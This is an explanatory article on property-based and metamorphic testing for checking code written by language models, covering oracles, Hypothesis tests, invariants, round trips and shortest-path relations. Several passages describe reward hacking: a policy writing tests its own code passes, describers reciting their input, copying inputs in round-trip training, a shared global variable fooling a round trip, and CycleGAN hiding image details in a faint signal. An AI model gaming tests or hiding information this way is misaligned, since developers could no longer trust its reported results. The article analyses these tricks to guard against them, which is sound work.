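# Property-based and metamorphic tests for checking model-written code without expected outputs

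## Checking a program when the right output is unknown

In most software tests, called example-based tests, a programmer writes down an input and the exact output a correct program would return for it, and the test fails if the program returns anything else. Property-based testing instead checks whether the program's outputs for many machine-generated inputs all meet a general condition. Metamorphic testing compares the outputs of several runs of the same program with one another. Both methods predate language models that write code, but they matter more now because a model often writes the tests along with the program, and then nobody has confirmed that the expected outputs are correct.

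A test needs an input and a way to judge the program's output. Computers can generate inputs by the million, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counts nearly four decades of research on generating them well. Judging the output requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output for a given input is acceptable. Barr and colleagues trace the term "oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978, and testers call the difficulty of finding a usable one the oracle problem. In a 1981 passage reprinted on the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden listed tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal requirements as possible oracles. Most of these work only if someone can get the answer another way.

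Often nobody knows what a program's correct output is. As the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out, people write some programs because they do not know the answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester can easily confirm that each step of the returned path follows an existing link, but confirming that no shorter path exists is much harder. The three conclude that for a network of nontrivial size there is no practical oracle, meaning a way to decide whether the output is correct.

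When programmers don't know the right output, they can write the program a second time, independently, and compare the two versions, though that doubles the work. They can also watch for crashes, which are wrong under almost any specification, or record the program's current output and treat it as the expected output in later tests. EvoSuite and Randoop, two tools that generate tests automatically, typically do the last of these. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) point out that a test based on the current output is unlikely to expose a fault already in the program.

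### A wrong expected output

Suppose a user asks a language model to write a function that counts the days between two dates, along with tests for it. The model writes a test for 28 February and 1 March 2100 and gives 2 as the expected output. The right answer is 1, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2100 has no 29 February.

If the model's code applies the full calendar rule, it returns 1 and the test fails. An automatic repair loop may then change the correct code to satisfy the faulty test. If the code makes the same mistake as the test and treats every fourth year as a leap year, it returns 2 and passes. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a false alarm when a correct program fails and a miss when an incorrect one passes. Human testers make both errors too, but a tester who works apart from the programmer has a fair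 chance of not repeating the programmer's mistake. A single model that writes both the code and the test is more likely to repeat its own.

Bodicoat and colleagues measured something close to this with older models. They took 36 real bugs from Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug, and deleted the test's assertions, the lines that state what must be true of the result. They then gave the rest of the test to GPT-4o mini or StarCoder and had the model write new ones. In the most generous setting, where the model also saw the whole buggy class, 76% of the attempts compiled and 58% passed on the corrected code. Roughly a quarter of the assertions that compiled therefore rejected a correct program. Both models are far out of date, so this figure should not be applied to current ones. The date example doesn't depend on the figure, because it requires only one mistake that the code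 and the test share.

### From expected outputs to properties

It is often possible to check an answer without knowing it beforehand. Chen and colleagues mention a program that solves a system of linear equations: substituting the solution back into the equations shows whether it satisfies them. For the day counter, adding the returned number of days to the earlier date must give the later date. Nobody has to work out how many days that is. (The check does need a trustworthy way to add days to a date. If the model wrote the addition as well, with the same leap-year slip, the two errors cancel and the check passes.)

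Conditions like these are properties. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form, in which *f* is the program and *x* ranges over all its possible inputs:

for all *x*: pre(*x*) ⇒ P(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here pre(*x*) is the precondition, which is true when *x* is a valid input for the program, and P is the property, which may refer to the output alone or to both the input and the output. The arrow means "implies", so the statement places no requirement on the output for an invalid input, such as 31 April for a date function. An example-based test is the special case in which *x* is one fixed input and P is "the output equals this value". A metamorphic relation extends the form slightly, since it also involves the output for a second, related input. For example, in a network of two-way links, the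 shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A.

The statement covers every valid input, usually far too many to try, so a property-based test only samples them. A single failure on a valid input disproves the statement, but no number of passes in such a test proves it. How strongly the passes support the statement depends on how often the generator, the code that draws the inputs, produces one that exposes a fault. If a fault shows on 5% of the inputs drawn, the chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. That chance rises to 37% if the fault shows on 1% of inputs, and to 90% if it shows on one in a thousand.

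### One test, line by line

Hypothesis is the standard example of a property-based testing library for Python. The following test uses it to check a sorting function, `my_sort`:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

number = st.floats().filter(lambda x: x == x)

@given(st.lists(number))
def test_output_is_ordered(xs):
    ys = my_sort(list(xs))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
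```

The first line loads the library, and the next builds a generator for single numbers (Hypothesis calls generators "strategies"). `st.floats()` draws floating-point numbers, including the infinities and NaN ("not a number"), a special value that represents an undefined result. The filter enforces the precondition by keeping a value only if it equals itself, as all floating-point values except NaN do.

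Without the filter, the test would raise false alarms. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a list containing NaN and at least one other number would fail the assertion even if `my_sort` worked correctly. The Hypothesis tutorial gives an example, a sorting test that passes on integers. When floating-point numbers are added, the library reports the list [1.0, nan, 0] as a counterexample. The tutorial's fix is to stop generating NaN, because sorting is not well defined for lists that contain it.

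`st.lists(number)` uses the number generator to generate lists, including the empty list, and `@given` makes Hypothesis run the function below once for each list. `my_sort` receives a copy of the list in case it rearranges its argument in place. The last line checks the property by pairing each element of the output with the next and requiring the first to be no larger than the second.

Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default, and `max_examples` changes the number. Inputs that fail the precondition do not count toward this limit, so a test that accepts only even integers will run about 200 times to check 100 of them. Programmers who use an `if` to leave the test early on invalid inputs, instead of filtering them out, may accidentally check fewer inputs than they intended. Hypothesis' *Adapting strategies* warns that the library counts these runs as passes even though the assertion never ran.

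When an input fails, Hypothesis searches for a smaller input that also fails, a process called shrinking. In Hypothesis' *Quickstart*, a test draws integers from 0 to 200 and asserts that each is below 50. Hypothesis reports 50, the smallest value that fails. Shrinking helps even more with lists. For example, a faulty sort that makes only one pass through the list, swapping neighbours that are out of order, handles every list of two numbers but fails on [1.0, 1.0, 0.0]. If the failure first appeared on a list of forty assorted numbers, Hypothesis can reduce that list to these three. It then reruns the smallest failing input to check that the failure repeats.

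This test does not include the correctly sorted list, but that is its author's choice, and the library does not require it. The sorting test in the Hypothesis tutorial generates its inputs but checks that each output equals the output of Python's built-in `sorted`. Here `sorted` is a reference solution, a program already accepted as correct. Comparing against a reference solution is a stronger test when one is available, so properties are mainly useful when there isn't one.

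### A partial oracle

Property-based and metamorphic tests have oracles in the broad sense that Barr and colleagues use, where an oracle is any rule that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour. The assertion in the sorting test is one such rule. People sometimes call these tests "oracle-free", and Chen and colleagues present their method as one for use "in the absence of test oracles". Both descriptions are correct only if "oracle" means a source of exact expected outputs.

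Checking only that the output is in order is a partial test, because a function that returns an empty list for every input passes it. Naziri and colleagues make the same point about a quicksort that drops elements. To catch it, a test must also check that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The example on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation instead requires an ordered output with the same *set* of elements as the input. Because a set ignores repetition, a function that turns [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3] still passes.

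Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness for a test oracle *D* by comparing it with a ground truth *G* that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D* ⇒ *G*), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (*G* ⇒ *D*). A true property, meaning one that every correct program satisfies, is complete but usually not sound. It is weak if it accepts many incorrect programs. A wrong property rejects some correct program, so it is not complete. Verdicts can still be mistaken when properties replace expected outputs, but the likely mistakes are different, and a short general condition may be easier to get right than a list of computed values.

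### Origins

Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report. They took the tests that a program passes, which testers usually set aside as uninformative, and used each input and its output to construct new inputs that might expose a hidden fault. They wanted the checks to be usable on live systems as well as in development, so they required that constructing a new input and checking its output take less time than running the program.

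Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced QuickCheck, the tool that gave property-based testing its usual form. It was a module of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The programmer wrote each property as an ordinary function returning true or false, and the tool ran it on 100 random inputs, discarding any that failed the property's precondition and giving up after 1,000 candidates. Claessen and Hughes credit an earlier system, DAISTS, with turning specifications directly into tests for abstract data types. A user, Andy Gill, added shrinking, which looks for smaller counterexamples. When Claessen and Hughes tested a program for unification, a standard operation in symbolic logic, they found no faults in the program but several in the properties they had written for it.

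Hypothesis was in use for Python by July 2015. That month, *Notes on Hypothesis performance tuning* advised users to put preconditions as early in a test as possible, so that tests waste little time on inputs they discard.

### Tests as a source of reward

Developers also use tests to train the models that write code. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several candidate programs for each programming task. The training software runs the tests on each program and turns the results into a number, the reward, for instance 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that programs like the higher-scoring ones become more probable. This update uses only the reward, so the policy also learns from the oracle's mistakes. The faulty test for the year 2100 rewards the wrong leap-year rule, and the ordering property, used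 alone, gives full reward to a function that returns an empty list. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns reward this way without doing the task its designers intended. A familiar case is a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. If the policy also writes the tests, it can learn to write ones that its own code passes whether or not the code is correct.

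## Conditions on one output, and round trips

The simplest properties need only one run of the program. An invariant is a condition on a single output, and sometimes also on the input that produced it. Programmers often write one as an assertion at the end of a function and call it a postcondition. For sorting, one invariant is that the output is in order, and another is that it is a rearrangement of the input.

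Let S(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is a correct output for the valid input *x*. An invariant P is true if every correct output meets it, that is, if S(*x*, *y*) implies P(*x*, *y*). A true invariant is complete if only correct outputs meet it, and partial if some incorrect output also does. (Barr and colleagues use "complete" in a weaker sense, and would call an invariant that is complete by this definition both sound and complete.) For sorting, "the output is in order" and "the output is a rearrangement of the input" are each partial, but together they are complete. An output that meets a complete invariant is correct, so a test can confirm it without an expected output.

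### Prime factors and graph colouring

Suppose a program takes a whole number *n* above 1 and returns a list of its prime factors. The natural invariant is that every number in the list is prime and their product is *n*. Each *n* has exactly one prime factorisation apart from the order of the factors, so the invariant is complete if order doesn't matter. For 360, only [2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5] and its rearrangements pass.

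For an input of 360, checking only the product would accept [4, 9, 10], which contains no primes, and checking only for primes would accept [2, 3, 5], which multiplies to 30. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, give the primality check, "all elements in the output must be prime", as an example of a partial specification. Their example of a useful error message comes from the product check, on a program whose prime factors of 4 multiply to only 2.

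Checking this invariant takes less work than factoring. A program that factors 8,051 by trial division has to try 22 primes before it reaches the divisor 83. Checking the answer [83, 97] takes one multiplication, plus four small divisions for each factor to confirm it is prime. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow, and RSA encryption depends on it.

He and colleagues measured a similar gap in a language model. On 100 competitive programming problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 63% of the time when it wrote solutions and 87% when it verified them. On the 34 hardest problems, the figures were 32% and 76%. Newer models solve many more such problems, so these figures are out of date, but the gap shows why a model may state a correct condition for a task it can't yet solve.

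The condition still has to be correct. If the test's own primality function accepts 1 as a prime, the list [1, 7] passes as a factorization of 7, and the invariant is no longer complete.

Graph colouring is less convenient. The task is to colour each vertex of a network, using as few colours as possible, so that no two directly linked vertices share a colour. Schools face this task when they timetable exams. The vertices are exams, a link joins two exams that have a student in common, and the colours are time slots.

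"No two neighbours share a colour" is a true invariant, and checking it takes one comparison per link. But a program can satisfy it on every network by giving each vertex its own colour. For example, a ring of six vertices needs only two colours, yet an answer with six also passes. The invariant doesn't limit the number of colours, and keeping that number low was the hard part of the task.

A tester can also limit the number of colours. If each vertex in turn gets the first colour that none of its neighbours already has, the colouring never uses more than *d* + 1 colours, where *d* is the largest number of neighbours any vertex has. The best colouring can't need more than that, so "at most *d* + 1 colours" is also a true invariant. On the ring, it allows three colours and rejects six.

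A three-colour answer still passes, though, so the invariant is still only a partial check. A complete test would have to show that no smaller number of colours works, which in general is about as hard as the original problem. Sometimes there is a short proof, because *k* vertices that are all linked to one another need at least *k* colours. But this proof isn't always available. A ring of five vertices, for example, needs three colours but has no three vertices that are all linked.

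The shortest-path program has the same difficulty. If the colouring task had set a fixed limit, such as "use at most four colours", validity and the number of colours would together make a complete invariant.

### Checks that recompute the answer

A test can also compute the answer itself and require the program's output to match. The invariant P(*x*, *y*) is then "*y* = *h*(*x*)", where *h* is a second program inside the test. This invariant is complete if *h* is correct and each input has only one right answer. But if a model wrote *h*, the test again relies on expected outputs that nobody has confirmed. The factorisation invariant avoids this problem because it only multiplies the factors and tests them for primality, without having to find them.

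Naziri and colleagues describe a test of this kind for cronie, a Unix job scheduler. A coding agent wrote it using Agentic-PBT, a prompt that directs the agent to write, run and revise property-based tests. The test runs cronie's `cronnext` program, which lists when a scheduled job will start. It also contains a 92-line Python model of the scheduler's manual, written by the same agent, that calculates the start times separately. The test checks that the two lists match.

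The test found that `cronnext` wrongly listed midnight at the start of Monday for a job set to run every second day of the week, counting from Sunday. The comparison was informative because cronie's developers and the language model had worked separately.

### Postconditions written by language models

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) measured how well earlier models wrote postconditions from a function's description. They used 164 Python problems from EvalPlus, an extension of the HumanEval coding benchmark, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and StarChat write ten postconditions per problem under each of four prompts. A postcondition counted as correct if the reference solution met it on all of the benchmark's test inputs, which averaged 775 per problem.

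GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions most often, 77% of the time, when the prompt asked it to capture only one aspect of the function's behaviour. With that prompt, ten tries produced at least one correct postcondition for 158 of the 164 problems. When the prompt left the scope open, GPT-4 often tried to specify the whole function, and only 63% of its postconditions were correct. However, the correct broader postconditions rejected more faulty programs, 85% on average compared with 52% for the narrow ones.

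One example of the trade-off is a problem where the function must replace spaces in a text with underscores, and any run of more than two spaces with a single hyphen. GPT-4's broad condition, a long expression about the pattern of underscores and hyphens, was wrong. Its narrow condition, that the result contains no spaces, was correct, but a function that always returns an empty string would pass it.

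Endres and colleagues then sorted 900 of GPT-4's narrow postconditions by what they checked. Almost half checked the output's type, such as "the result is an integer". These were the weakest, rejecting 27% of the faulty programs on average. The 17.5% that equated part of the output with some other expression rejected 89%.

Showing the models the reference solution did not significantly increase how often their postconditions were correct. Those postconditions rejected slightly more faulty programs, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The increase was apparently because more of them recomputed the answer by reimplementing the solution.

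Some errors came from ambiguous descriptions. One function was supposed to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or removing every number that occurs more than once. Its author meant the second, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading, so one of them was wrong. A programmer who sees both can notice the ambiguity and choose the intended one.

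The method also caught 64 historical bugs in Java projects. One bug was in a function that reverses the direction of a line in space, which kept only about ten digits of precision. GPT-4 wrote the assertion that the new direction equals the old one negated, and the buggy version fails it. This assertion nearly recomputes the function's result, but the calculation is short enough for a reader to check at a glance.

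The models in this study are long out of date, and later work has moved from single assertions to whole tests. Naziri and colleagues classified 500 sampled tests that Agentic-PBT wrote with Claude Opus 5. They estimate that the main check in 47.5% of Agentic-PBT's tests is an invariant of one output. They group tests that compute their own expected output, such as the cronie test, with invariants, so the share that states a condition without recomputing the answer is probably smaller.

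### The round-trip property

Many programs come in pairs that undo each other: compress and decompress, encrypt and decrypt, save and load. If *f* is the first operation and *g* the second, the round-trip property is

*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for every valid *x*

A round-trip test applies a function *f* to an input *x*, applies the inverse of *f* to the result, and checks that this returns *x*, so the test can be written without knowing what *f*(*x*) should look like. Round trips are the main check in only 3.5% of Agentic-PBT's tests, since most functions have no inverse to test against.

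A pair of functions *f* and *g* has the round-trip property exactly when *f* loses no information, meaning that it gives different outputs for different inputs, and *g* reverses *f* on the values that *f* produces. If *f* gave the same output for two different inputs, *g* could return the right input for only one of them. Conversely, whenever *f* loses no information, some function *g* undoes it. The property guarantees less than it may seem to, because it allows the outputs of *f* to take any form and allows *g* to do anything with values that *f* never produces.

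Run-length encoding is a simple compression method that replaces each run of a repeated letter with the letter and a count, so `aaab` becomes `a3b1`. The following faulty versions show what a round-trip test catches and misses.

| Fault | Encoding of `aaab` | Round trip | Extra check that catches the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder drops the last run | `a3` | fails | none needed |
| Both functions return their input unchanged | `aaab` | passes | format: a count must follow each letter |
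| The encoder never merges repeated letters | `a1a1a1b1` | passes | length: 100 equal letters must take at most 4 characters |
| The encoder writes each count one too high, and the decoder subtracts one | `a4b2` | passes | known encoding: `aaab` must give `a3b1` |

The simplest degenerate solution, one that meets the property without doing the task, is to return the input unchanged. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, point out a more general one. Any function *A* can be turned into a function *B* that returns the input along with *A*'s answer, *B*(*x*) = (*x*, *A*(*x*)). To invert *B*, a program only has to return the first item, so the round trip succeeds even if *A*(*x*) is wrong for every input.

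In the last row of the table, the two errors cancel. This can happen in practice when one model writes both functions, because both may contain the same error about the file format. The pair works until somebody opens the file with another program. Checking the encoder against one known encoding exposes the fault in the table, but it requires a correct expected output. That output should come from the format's documentation or an established program, because the model could repeat its error there. One example can still miss other faults. If the encoder wrote the digits of counts above 9 in reverse and the decoder reversed them back, `aaab` would still give `a3b1`. Decoding the output with an independent, established decoder is a stronger check, where one exists.

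No lossless compressor can make every file smaller, so a property that requires this is wrong. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits and only 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 shorter ones, so if every string became shorter, at least two would share an encoding. The length bound has to be limited to inputs that the method ought to compress, such as 100 equal letters.

An encoder and decoder can also pass the round trip, the format check and the length bound by sharing a global variable. The encoder saves its input in the variable and returns a short, well-formed string, and the decoder ignores the string and reads the variable. Running the decoder in a separate process, without access to the encoder's memory or files, prevents this.

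### From code to a description and back

A round trip can also test a language model. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, wanted to measure coding ability without paying people to write task descriptions. They took a few lines from an existing program and had a model describe them in English. They then replaced the lines with a "to do" comment containing the description, and had the model write the missing code. The score for a piece of code *x* is

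RTC(*x*) = E<sub>*y*∼*M*(*x*)</sub> E<sub>*x′*∼*M*<sup>−1</sup>(*y*)</sub> [sim(*x′*, *x*)]

Here *M* is the model used to describe code, *M*<sup>−1</sup> is the model used to write code from a description, *y* is a description, and *x′* is the regenerated code. E is an average, which Allamanis and colleagues estimated from three descriptions and one program per description. The function sim is 1 if the regenerated code passes all the original project's unit tests and 0 if it fails any.

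A round trip through English needs those unit tests because different programs can behave identically, so requiring the same text would be too strict. Maveli and colleagues likewise distinguish lossless compression, which must return exactly the original data, from a round trip through English, which need only preserve behaviour. The English round trip therefore still depends on an oracle, and its score is only as reliable as the tests.

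Across seven models, round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.96 with ordinary HumanEval results but were much lower. DeepSeek-Coder 33B solved 75.6% of the problems when given the benchmark's descriptions but completed only 40.2% of the round trips. One reason is that the benchmark's descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which the model was not told to include in its own.

Allamanis and colleagues guarded against two shortcuts. The first arises when the missing code is obvious from its surroundings, so the description contributes nothing. To detect this, they replaced the description with an empty instruction ("TODO: Implement.") and measured how far the score dropped. It dropped by 30 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder and not at all for PaLM 2-S, the weakest model.

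The other shortcut is for the describer to "ignore the instruction and recite its input", so the programmer only has to copy it. This is the unchanged-input solution again. Limiting each description to 128 characters prevents this for all but short pieces of code. Allamanis and colleagues thought models with ordinary training were unlikely to take this shortcut, but warned that it could arise naturally in a model trained to maximise the round-trip score.

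Errors can cancel here as well. If a describer always calls a multiplier an adder, and a programmer always builds a multiplier when asked for an adder, the code survives the trip even though the description is false. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used round trips to select training data for Verilog, a language for designing circuits. They kept a description only if another model could rebuild an equivalent circuit from it. They also proved that both steps must be accurate if the trip always preserves the circuit's behaviour. But the proof assumes that if a model always gives the same output for an input, that output is accurate, which rules out the consistent adder-multiplier mix-up. Using one model to describe and another to rebuild, as they did, makes a shared mix-up less likely in practice.

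Later studies use the same round trip to judge the descriptions. *SONAR* (2026) presents a method that scores code summaries using regenerated code. The usual practice is to compare a summary with one written by a developer, but according to the paper, this penalises good summaries when the developer's is poor or simply different.

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe each of 11 files from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and then rebuild the whole file from that description alone. On average, the rebuilt files passed 32% of the original tests. Four never passed any, mostly because one bad import or syntax error stopped all the tests from running.

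Since a description that copied the file would score well but be useless, Arman and Molybog also measured each description's length relative to its code. Longer descriptions scored much better, with a correlation of 0.88. The only file that scored perfectly every time was 48 lines long, and its description was 1.57 times as long as the code. The regenerated files differed from the originals, so they weren't simply copies. But a description that long hardly summarises the code, and the score alone would not have shown this.

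Arman and Molybog then searched for a better description-writing prompt and found one that produced descriptions from which files could be fully regenerated, including files not used in the search. When a coding agent had to fix a problem without seeing the source file, having one of these descriptions raised the share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could see the file, as it normally can, the description gave no benefit, so a description that allows full regeneration can still add nothing for a reader who has the code.

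### Training on a round trip

A round trip can also provide a training reward without labelled examples. *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to document code and then rebuild it from the documentation, rewarding similarity between the rebuilt code and the original. The share of HumanEval problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 81.7% to 83.5%. On Ruby problems, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 0% to 10.6%.

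A filter required each document to contain a description, a sample input and output, and the function's opening line, and it removed any text after these parts. This would remove a function body copied at the end, but not code pasted into the description. In the example that Xu and colleagues print, training turned a vague summary of a login function into an almost step-by-step account. They count this as an improvement, and it is one for rebuilding the code, but it also shows that the reward favours documents that contain more and more of the program.

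The copying that Allamanis and colleagues warned about has appeared in chemistry. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce outputs from which a frozen copy of the same model could recover the input. One task was retrosynthesis, which means naming the chemicals that react to make a given molecule. The input and output use the same text notation for molecules, so the model being trained could earn the reward by repeating its input.

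Kong and colleagues stopped this with a format check that used chemistry software to require several distinct, valid chemicals. They weighted it so heavily that no badly formed output could outscore a well-formed one. With the check, 32.3% of answers exactly matched the known starting chemicals, compared with 15.7% without it. The check made almost no difference when the task was producing a molecule from an English description (55.3% against 55.0%), because a copied input would have been in the wrong notation. Describing code is probably closer to retrosynthesis, since an English comment can easily contain copied code.

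A format check isn't always enough. CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, trains two neural networks together. For instance, one turns aerial photographs into street maps, and the other turns maps back into photographs. The training rewards the networks for producing images that look like real maps and photographs, which works as a format check, and for recovering the original image after a round trip.

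In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained the model on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details that the generated maps didn't appear to show. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, yet the dots came back in the right places in the reconstructed photograph. When the researchers amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in parts that had looked empty. The first network had encoded details of the photograph in that signal, and the second had learned to decode them.

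They confirmed this by disturbing the map. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, did nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother disturbances, spread over neighbouring pixels, had little effect, so the second network relied much more on the hidden signal than on the visible map.

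The training objective made some trick of this kind almost unavoidable. A street map doesn't record the colour of roofs or the position of trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map. A correct translator has to discard those details, and no second network can then restore them. The round-trip property is therefore wrong for this task, since a correct translator fails it. Summaries of code can have the same problem. Some of Arman and Molybog's files failed because the description left out the exact wording of an output that the tests checked, and a good summary might well omit that wording.

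Where a round trip is still useful, Chu and colleagues' experiment suggests another safeguard, which is to alter the intermediate value without changing its intended meaning. For images, this can mean adding slight noise or applying JPEG compression. For code, a different model could paraphrase the description before the programmer model sees it, which would remove anything that depended on odd spacing or unusual wording.

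## Relations between several runs

The previous section's checks are of little use for the shortest-path program. A condition on one output can't easily show that no shorter path exists, and a tester can't recover the network from the length of one path. But the tester can run the program again on a related input and check whether the two answers are consistent.

A metamorphic relation has two parts. The input relation fixes how the second input differs from the first, and the output relation is what must then hold between the outputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes this as an implication, R<sub>i</sub> ⇒ R<sub>o</sub>. With the inputs and outputs filled in, it becomes

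R<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *x′*) ⇒ R<sub>o</sub>(*x*, *x′*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*))

Testers call *x* the source input and *x′* the follow-up input. The usual first example is the sine function, which Segura, Sánchez and colleagues use in their survey. The input relation is *x′* = π − *x* and the output relation is *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), because sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every *x*. So a tester can check that sin 12 equals sin(π − 12) without knowing the correct value of either.

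Suppose a program computes the sine as *x* − *x*³/6, which is accurate only near zero. The tester picks a source input, say 1, and subtracts it from π to get the follow-up input, about 2.1416. The program returns 0.8333 for the first and 0.5046 for the second. These differ, so the program is faulty. Both outputs are in fact wrong, since the true value is 0.8415, but the test alone shows only that at least one of them is. (The comparison has to allow a tiny difference, because computers round π and most sines.)

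The same relation applies to every source input a generator can draw. In Hypothesis, a programmer writes the relation like any other property but calls the program one extra time.

Some relations need more than two runs. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a metamorphic relation over two or more inputs. Under a progressive income tax, for example, each extra thousand pounds of income should add at least as much tax as the thousand before it, which takes three runs to check. The follow-up input can also depend on the first output. If a program reports that the shortest path from A to B passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the distance from A to B. This definition also covers round trips, where the encoded value is the follow-up input, and some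 of the studies below count them as metamorphic relations.

### Shortest paths

Let *d*(*G*, *a*, *b*) be the length of the shortest path between vertices *a* and *b* in a network *G*. The links run both ways, and each has a positive length, called its weight. The following relations hold:

- Swapping the ends changes nothing: *d*(*G*, *b*, *a*) = *d*(*G*, *a*, *b*). Any path has the same length when walked backwards.
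- Adding a link never lengthens the distance: if *G′* is *G* with one more link, *d*(*G′*, *a*, *b*) ≤ *d*(*G*, *a*, *b*). Every old path is still there.
- Multiplying all weights by a positive number *k* multiplies the distance by *k*. Every path grows by the same factor, so the shortest one stays the shortest.

In a triangle graph, A–B has weight 4, A–C has weight 1 and B–C has weight 5. A faulty shortest-path program always follows the lightest link to a vertex it hasn't visited. From A to B, it goes through C and returns 6. From B to A, it goes directly and returns 4. Swapping the ends exposes the fault without anyone having to work out that 4 is correct. Adding a link exposes it too, because the program returns 4 from A to B without A–C and 6 with it, and an extra link should never make the shortest path longer.

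A function that always returns 0 satisfies all three relations, since 0 = 0, 0 ≤ 0 and 0 = *k* × 0. More generally, if a function satisfies them, so does that function multiplied by any constant *c* ≥ 0, because both sides of each relation are multiplied by *c*. A program that returns double the correct distance (*c* = 2) therefore also satisfies them.

The invariant that distinct vertices are a positive distance apart rules out a function that always returns 0, but not one that doubles every distance. One exact example rules out both. In a chain A–B–C with edge weights 2 and 3, the distance from A to C must be 5.

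| What the faulty function returns | Swap ends | Add a link | Scale weights | Positive distance | Chain example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the route along the lightest links | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Number of links, ignoring weights | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Length of the longest path without repeated vertices | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
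| Always 0 | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Twice the true distance | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Smallest weight anywhere in the network | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

"Fails" means that some input exposes the fault, but the generator still has to produce such an input. The chain example misses two of these faults because a chain has only one path, but the relations catch both.

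A relation can also predict how much an answer changes. If the new link joins *a* and *b* directly and has weight *w*, the new distance must be the smaller of *w* and the old distance. The doubling program fails this test when the true distance is 5 and *w* is 3, because it returns 10 before the link is added and 6 after, and the smaller of 10 and 3 is 3. The function that returns 0 still passes.

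### How many relations it takes

In *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how close a set of relations comes to an ordinary oracle. They chose five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, including one that multiplies sparse matrices and one that packs items into several knapsacks. A tool made 4,733 mutants of these programs, each with one small fault, such as a changed arithmetic operator.

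The testers were computing students who had never used metamorphic testing. After three hours of training, they worked alone for up to 90 minutes on each program. In total, they found 99 distinct valid relations and 11 invalid ones that the trainers removed.

Liu and colleagues compared the relations with two kinds of random testing. One had no oracle and noticed only crashes (including infinite loops), while the other compared each mutant's output with that of the correct program. Each method could use up to 1,000 inputs, and follow-up inputs counted towards the limit. The score for a set of relations was

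(*n*<sub>MT</sub> − *n*<sub>crash</sub>) / (*n*<sub>oracle</sub> − *n*<sub>crash</sub>)

where each *n* is the number of mutants a method caught and MT stands for metamorphic testing. A score of 0 means the relations did no better than watching for crashes, and 1 means they did as well as the correct program.

On their own, 19 of the 99 relations scored at least 0.9 and 55 scored at least 0.5, but 14 scored below 0.1. Sets of relations scored much higher. Reaching 0.9 took an average of three relations for matrix multiplication, four each for the knapsack program and a program that simplifies finite automata, five for a nearest-neighbour search and six for a set-covering program. Using all the relations for a program gave scores from 0.96 to 1.18. Scores above 1 were possible because the follow-up inputs exercised the programs in ways the random inputs hadn't.

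The relations also found three real faults in the original programs before any mutants were made. For example, 17 of the matrix program's 22 relations exposed a wrong array index.

Choosing varied relations also helped. Four experienced assessors grouped each program's relations by similarity, and Liu and colleagues then drew relations from different groups. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, these sets caught significantly more mutants than random sets of the same size, and their results varied less.

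The programs were short and clearly specified, and the trainers had already removed the wrong relations. Changing a single operator also seldom makes a program as consistently wrong as the doubling program, so catching code built on a mistaken idea may take more than six relations, or an exact example.

### Relations that language models propose

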